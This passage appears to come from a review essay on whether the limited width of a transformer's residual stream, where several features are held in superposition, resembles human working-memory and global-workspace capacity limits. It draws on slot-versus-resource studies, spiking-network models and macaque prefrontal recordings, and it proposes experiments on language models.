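Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, studied this method on a search problem. The model reads a list of one-way connections between points and has to decide which of two destinations it can reach from a given start. They prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem by keeping every point reached so far in one vector. If u₁ to uₙ are the directions of those points, the vector is

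(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / √n

At the next step, attention uses this vector to find all the connections that lead from any of the n points and adds the points they lead to, so the model follows many search paths in parallel.

A trained model with two layers and a width of 768 solved nearly all the test problems, which needed three or four steps. With written reasoning, the same model solved about 75% and a 12-layer model solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%. In the first case, the model's vectors were more closely aligned with points within reach than with others, as the proof predicts. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) proposes that such vectors arise in training because the strength with which the model follows any one connection stays limited, so it keeps exploring several.

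This is the clearest case here of one vector carrying several contents that the model uses in the same step. It doesn't show how many contents one vector could hold. The proof gives each token a direction perpendicular to all the others, so the required width grows with the vocabulary. The "superposition" in the title means a sum of several states, not the storage of more features than there are dimensions. The model also applies the same operation to every point and never has to combine points.

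The final choice between two destinations is easy, too. If the vector held n points with random directions in 768 dimensions, the readout for a reachable destination would be about 1/√n higher than for an unreachable one, and the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. The model would almost never choose wrongly with 25 points in the vector, but it would err about 2.5% of the time with 100 and about 16% with 400. Interference would make accuracy decline gradually, with no sharp cutoff at a fixed number of paths.

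The trained model also favours some paths over others. At the first step, its second layer gave connections from reachable points an average attention score of 2.12 and the others 0.04. By the fourth step, these scores were 0.29 and 0.12, but connections on the correct path scored 2.23. Some of the drop is unavoidable because more connections share the attention. The high score for the correct path suggests that the model prioritises the contents most likely to be useful, although the others remain present.

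### How to test the vector itself

To isolate the effect of width, researchers would have to pass the same contents through a single vector in models that differ only in width. None of these studies does this. Even the continuous-thought model can attend to the list of connections and its own earlier vectors.

A test could have the model read a list of items and pass only its final vector to a second stage, with attention to everything earlier blocked. The second stage would then answer questions about one item, or questions that require several items together, such as which of three people owns both the oldest and the most expensive car. The test would have to block attention to every earlier position, because if even one stayed visible, each layer of the second stage could read a different layer's vector from it.

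The models would need the same training data and depth, and the same number of attention heads and MLP neurons. Widening the stream would still enlarge the weight matrices that read from it and write to it. As a check, researchers could shrink only the transferred vector in one model and retrain the second stage. They should also measure how accurately the vector represents each old item as new ones arrive.

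The rival explanations predict different results:

| Main cause of the errors | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Attention selects the wrong position | Few errors remain in the second stage, because there is only one position to select |
| Too little training on such tasks | Practice with longer lists raises the limit at every width |
| Failure to bind features | The model remembers the features but combines them wrongly, and extra width helps only if it learns to separate them |
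| Interference within the vector | Accuracy falls gradually, and doubling the width roughly doubles the load at which it reaches a given level |

A model could fail for more than one reason at once, and a failure to bind is a form of interference when two objects use the same directions. Running a version of the test in which each item keeps its own position would show how much of the drop in performance comes from forcing the items into one vector.

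Linear transformers, a related architecture, do seem to have a limit set by the number of dimensions. They replace the search through earlier positions with a running memory of fixed size. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schlag and colleagues that such a memory exceeds its capacity once the text has more tokens than its keys have dimensions. A standard transformer avoids this limit by keeping a separate entry for every token.

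## Human working memory and the kind of limit the theory requires

Interference in a shared vector makes each readout slightly worse with every added feature, but it never keeps a feature out. The workspace that Dehaene describes admits one content at a time while the others wait. If global workspace theory requires that kind of limit, the residual stream's width could severely restrict a language model without giving it anything like a workspace limit. The human evidence is less clear-cut, because people have at least two relevant limits and psychologists disagree about whether the better-known one is graded.

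### One at a time, or about four

Dehaene and Naccache describe the workspace as a bottleneck that limits attention to one representation at a time. They cite inattentional blindness, as when people fail to notice the person in the gorilla suit, and the psychological refractory period. In the latter, when people have to respond quickly to two stimuli that arrive close together, processing the first can delay processing of the second by hundreds of milliseconds.

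The usual explanation of the delay is a queue. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds of perception, 200 of decision and 100 of movement, and the second stimulus appears 50 milliseconds after the first. The first decision runs from 100 to 300 milliseconds. The second stimulus is ready at 150, but its decision has to wait until 300, so the second response comes at 600 milliseconds instead of 450.

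A shared resource would produce the same delay. Suppose both decisions can run together, each at half speed. The first then finishes at 450 milliseconds instead of 300. By then the second is three quarters done, and it finishes at 500, exactly when it would have in the queue. Michael Tombu and Pierre Jolicœur proposed a model of this kind in 2003. It differs from a strict queue in that sharing slows the first response. The late second response therefore can't show on its own that central processing handles one content at a time.

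Inattentional blindness is also weak evidence for a capacity of one object. People who miss the gorilla are usually counting passes in a ball game, which means following several players and a ball, so whatever occupies their workspace has several parts. The effect shows that attention to one task can exclude something irrelevant to it, but not how many objects the task may involve.

The second limit is on how many items people can remember for a few seconds. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put it at about four chunks. A chunk is a group that a person treats as a unit, so "FBI" is one chunk for most adults and three for someone who doesn't know the abbreviation. Cowan attributed the limit to the focus of attention, which on his account holds about four items at once, while Dehaene and Naccache limit it to one. Dehaene and Naccache accept that working memory holds three or four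 items, so on their account either most of those items must be outside the workspace at any given moment, or several must form a single content.

A network can combine both numbers. In *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity*, each item has its own group of neurons, and activity temporarily strengthens the connections within the group. When the network holds two items, their groups fire in alternating bursts. Only one group is active at a time, and the strengthened connections preserve the other item until its group fires again. With the study's settings, the network could hold three items, and a fourth disrupted the alternation. The network could hold more items when the connections stayed strong for longer.

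The human working-memory limit of four items may therefore be the wrong comparison for a single vector in a transformer. If remembered items are held outside the workspace, they are more like the contents of earlier token positions.

### Slots or a shared resource

The dispute over the second limit is about what happens when people try to remember a fifth item. According to slot models, working memory has a few slots, each of which holds one item with fixed precision, and people remember nothing about items that don't get a slot. According to resource models, people spread a limited resource over all the items, so each added item makes their memory of the others less precise.

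Steven Luck and Edward Vogel (1997) provided the classic evidence for slots. They briefly showed people a set of coloured squares, then, after about a second, a second set that was either identical or had one colour changed. People were almost always right with up to three squares and got steadily worse from four to twelve. Researchers often convert such scores into a capacity, K. For tests that ask about a single item, Cowan's formula is

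K = N × (share of changes detected − share of false alarms)

where N is the number of items. Someone who sees eight squares, detects 65% of changes and reports a change in 15% of unchanged cases has a K of 4. But the formula assumes that people either remember an item or know nothing about it. It gives a number of items even if they have a blurred memory of all eight, so a K of 4 is not evidence for four slots.

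Luck and Vogel also found that people remembered objects with four features each, such as colour, size and orientation, just as well as objects with only one. If every feature added interference, four such objects should have been much harder to remember. In experiments by Mary Wheeler and Anne Treisman (2002), however, memory for two-coloured squares depended on the number of colours, not the number of squares.

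Weiwei Zhang and Luck (2008) used a task that measures precision. People saw several coloured squares and, after a short delay, indicated the colour of one of them on a colour wheel. The error is the angle between the true colour and the answer, up to 180 degrees. The table shows what two simple models predict. One has three slots, each with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The other has a resource divided equally among the items, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees for one item and a variance that grows in proportion to the number of items.

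| Squares shown | Slots: answers within 20° | Slots: answers more than 60° off | Resource: answers within 20° | Resource: answers more than 60° off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.3% | 68% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.3% | 44% | 8% |
| 6 | 40% | 33% | 32% | 22% |

With six squares, the slot model predicts a narrow peak of accurate answers on top of a flat layer of random guesses, while the resource model predicts one broad hump. Zhang and Luck found the pattern predicted by the slot model, and the peak was about as narrow with six squares as with three.

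However, precision fell between one and three squares, which fixed slots don't predict. Zhang and Luck suggested that spare slots can hold copies of the same item. Averaging three independent copies reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √3, so up to three items this version predicts the same loss of precision as the resource model in the table. Their predictions differ only above three items.

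Paul Bays and Masud Husain (2008) asked people to judge which way one item had moved or turned between two displays. Precision fell when there were two items instead of one, and kept falling as the number increased, with no abrupt change at four. People also remembered an item more precisely, and the others less precisely, if they had attended to it or were about to look at it. Wei Ji Ma, Husain and Bays argued for the resource view in a 2014 review, *Changing concepts of working memory*. A sum of overlapping feature directions would produce the same steady increase in error, because its error variance also grows in proportion to the number of active features.

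Resource models also had to change to explain the apparently random answers. Their proponents suggested that precision varies from item to item and from trial to trial, so some items get so little of the resource that answers about them are close to guesses. Bays and colleagues also found that people sometimes reported the colour of a different square, which is a failure of binding rather than a missing memory.

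After these changes, the models disagree mainly about whether some items leave no trace at all. In their 2019 commentary *Working Memory*, Adam and Serences still call this a key debate. They cite experiments by Adam and others in which the answers for some items in large displays were uniformly distributed, as they would be if people had forgotten those items completely.

Mark Schurgin, John Wixted and Timothy Brady (2020) explained the flat part of the error distribution differently. Colours far from the true one on the wheel all look about equally unlike it, so a noisy memory is about equally likely to lead to any of them. In their model, every colour on the wheel gets a noisy signal that depends on its similarity to the target, and people choose the colour with the strongest signal. The model reproduced the error distributions with a single parameter for memory strength and no guessing.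 In this model, an answer that looks like a guess can come from a weak memory. Choosing the strongest signal is very similar to reading a vector by choosing the best match.

Three or four items is therefore a well-supported summary of how people perform, but the evidence does not show that working memory has that many slots. A language model that loses accuracy gradually could still resemble human working memory, and finding that its accuracy drops after four items would not show that it has slots.

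### Neurons that several memories share

Bouchacourt and Buschman simulated a network of spiking neurons that is a close biological counterpart to superposition. They describe it briefly in *A flexible model of working memory* (2018) and more fully in a 2019 article with the same title. It has eight sensory networks of 512 neurons each, one for each place where an item can appear. Within a sensory network, each neuron responds most strongly to one colour. These networks can't keep a colour active on their own. They share a second layer of 1,024 neurons, each with two-way connections to a random 30% or so of the sensory neurons.

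A colour activates a random subset of the shared neurons, which send activity back and keep the colour active after the stimulus has gone. The feedback also reaches the other sensory networks, but in a scrambled pattern that adds only a little noise. Because the connections are random, the network can hold any colour without having learned it. Bouchacourt and Buschman argue that this flexibility limits capacity, because memories that share neurons interfere with each other.

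Each neuron receives balanced excitation and inhibition, so when more items arrive, inhibition weakens the response to each one. If an item's activity becomes too weak for feedback to sustain, the item is lost. In one simulated trial with seven colours, only four remained after the delay.

An example with invented numbers shows how gradual weakening can produce a sudden loss. Suppose each of n items has a strength of 1/(1 + 0.4(n − 1)) and needs a strength of at least 0.4 to persist. One item has a strength of 1, two have 0.71 each, three have 0.56 and four have 0.45. Five would have only 0.38, so they can't all persist. Random noise makes one fade first, it stops inhibiting the others, and the remaining four return to 0.45. An observer would measure a capacity of exactly four, although the network has no slots and the first four items had already weakened one another.

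Adam and Serences call this kind of storage "some-or-none". The network loses some items completely, as in a slot model, and remembers the rest less precisely as their number grows, as in a resource model. The remaining colours also drift from their original values because weaker feedback corrects less of the noise, and items disappear sooner when there are more of them.

Bouchacourt and Buschman could not remove the limit in their model by strengthening the connections. Any setting strong enough to hold every item also produced memories of items that had never appeared. Setting a threshold for reading a feature from a vector involves the same tradeoff between misses and false alarms. A larger shared layer should reduce interference between memories, as a wider vector would between features. The separate sensory networks are a deliberate simplification, though, and a simulation that reproduces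 human performance doesn't establish that the brain works this way.

Recordings from monkeys show a more orderly arrangement. For *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (2022), Xie, Hu and colleagues trained two monkeys to remember a sequence of two or three locations, chosen from six on a ring, and to look at them in the same order after a delay. They recorded more than 5,300 prefrontal neurons in total. During the delay, the neurons' activity was approximately a sum of separate contributions, one for each place in the sequence. Each contribution lay in its own two-dimensional subspace, and these subspaces were nearly perpendicular.

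About a third of the neurons contributed to each subspace, and the groups overlapped heavily. Many neurons preferred one location for the first item in the sequence and a different location for the second, so the items did not each have their own set of neurons. *Effective Visual Working Memory Capacity* reports a consistent earlier conclusion by Warden and Miller, that a single prefrontal population represents several objects and their order. Xie and colleagues compare their result to vector symbolic architectures, with each location bound to its place in the order.

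The subspaces partly overlapped. Those for neighbouring places in the sequence overlapped more than those for distant places, and the second and third overlapped more than the first and second. Similarly, the monkeys mostly made mistakes by swapping neighbouring items, and did so more often later in the sequence. The signal for location was also weaker for later items and almost undetectable on trials where the monkey misremembered them. These correlations are consistent with interference, but they don't show that overlap caused the mistakes.

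Later work adds evidence that the subspaces matter for behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex*, found that activity in these subspaces predicted monkeys' behaviour on individual trials when the task was to sort the remembered items. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, report that rhythmic activity helps assign each incoming item to the right subspace, and that this process breaks down on error trials.

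Three two-dimensional subspaces use only six dimensions of a population with thousands of neurons, so the monkeys can't have run out of dimensions. Their neurons used nearly separate directions for each place in the order. In Gong's n-back study, by contrast, open language models represented letters along the same directions wherever they occurred in the sequence, and the letters interfered. Using nearly separate subspaces reduces interference without more neurons, but it requires a way to direct each item to its own subspace. Xie and colleagues tested at most three items, so their results don't show what happens at the limit.

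### Must entry be all-or-none?

Dehaene and Naccache hold that a content is either in the workspace or not. In their account of ignition, brain activity rises suddenly about a quarter of a second after the stimulus and spreads widely. If the stimulus is exactly at the threshold of visibility, the responses over many trials can form two separate groups instead of one. A content in the workspace can be more or less intense, but its presence should depend on whether competing contents already occupy the available capacity. Interference alone is therefore not the kind of limit this view requires.

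This argument combines two properties that can occur separately. Entry to the workspace is all-or-none if a content switches on abruptly as its own strength increases. Capacity is limited if other contents make it harder for that content to enter or stay. Light switches on separate circuits are all-or-none but don't compete, while taps on one pipe compete for pressure but have no threshold. Two groups of responses to a single stimulus are therefore evidence for all-or-none entry (ignition), but not for a capacity of one. The same applies to Claude settling on one country when the input was a blend of two.

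The all-or-none side also has to concede that a continuous medium can produce discrete results. Dehaene and Naccache already accept this for the brain, where they describe the workspace as a continuous system that behaves in an all-or-none, symbolic way. In Bouchacourt and Buschman's network, interference even causes the loss of whole items. Interference can't fully explain a workspace limit, but it could cause the shortage that competition then resolves. Defenders of all-or-none entry also can't treat the number of human memory slots as settled evidence for their view.

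In the simulated network, an item survives or disappears because activity repeatedly circulates between the two layers. A transformer has no such loop within a single pass, but successive layers could have a similar effect. Dehaene and Naccache note that several researchers consider a stack of layers equivalent to a recurrent network. If each layer squared the strengths of two contents and rescaled them to add up to 1, strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 would become 0.69 and 0.31 after one layer, 0.84 and 0.16 after two, and 0.96 and 0.04 after three. The small initial advantage grows because of the squaring and rescaling, not because the contents' directions overlap.

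A defender of graded limits can reply that they lead to selection if errors rise steeply enough as features are added. When later components check for a large number of possible features, false alarms increase quickly once the vector contains more than a few dozen equally strong features. Training penalises the resulting mistakes, so a model near that point would benefit from writing fewer features or suppressing less useful ones. People seem to do something similar when they remember attended items more precisely and other items less precisely.

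This reply requires a mechanism that selects contents, because interference affects important and unimportant contents alike. It also requires evidence that large models are near the steep part of the curve. Components that detect a single feature reach that part only at much higher loads, so there is no single load at which the whole network would begin to degrade. Researchers who found selection in a model would still have to show that it developed because of interference and not because the task requires only a few contents.

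A more radical reply is that a workspace requires only that capacity be scarce. A workspace lets many processes share information that matters to the task. If they can't share everything accurately, the system has to prioritize, whether its limit is hard or graded. Nobody would conclude that people lack a workspace if resource models of working memory were right. Dehaene and Naccache could answer that working memory and the workspace have different limits, but the reply still has some force, because broadcasting information to many processes doesn't by itself require a fixed number of places.

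If the theory requires only scarcity, it loses some of its most distinctive predictions. In the attentional blink, for example, scarcity alone would allow the second stimulus to be partly seen. Scarcity is also too common to identify a workspace, since it occurs in any noisy channel with several users and any small network that stores features in superposition. The system must also prioritize some contents, because otherwise it may just represent everything badly. Tait, Rode and Bensemann's checklist excludes such arbitrary degradation.

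The most defensible position lies between the two. A workspace limit doesn't require a fixed number of slots, and interference may determine how much room there is, but some other mechanism has to select among contents when there isn't room for all of them. Giving up all-or-none entry as well would revise the theory that Dehaene and Naccache defend. That revision might be reasonable, but a graded limit in a language model would then support the revised theory, not theirs.

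The biological model suggests that a network could have both kinds of limit at once. *Near-random connections support top-down feature-based attentional modulations in early sensory cortex* adapts a network with the same basic design, partly because that design can keep a relevant stimulus stable while an irrelevant one competes with it. Researchers could look for both limits in a language model by extending two tests that Dehaene and Naccache proposed, one with inputs of graded strength and one with two concepts at once. They would plant one concept at full strength and gradually increase the strength of a second, in a task that needs both.

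If the limit comes only from interference, the second concept should grow smoothly as its input strengthens, while the first becomes slightly less accurate. If there are fixed slots and one is free, the second concept should appear suddenly, at the same input strength whether or not the first is present, and leave the first unchanged. If the network combines interference with amplification, the second concept should also appear suddenly, but it would need a stronger input when the first is present, and each would be less accurate than it is alone. Repeating the test with more concepts, in models that differ only in width, would show whether a wider vector lets more concepts into the workspace.
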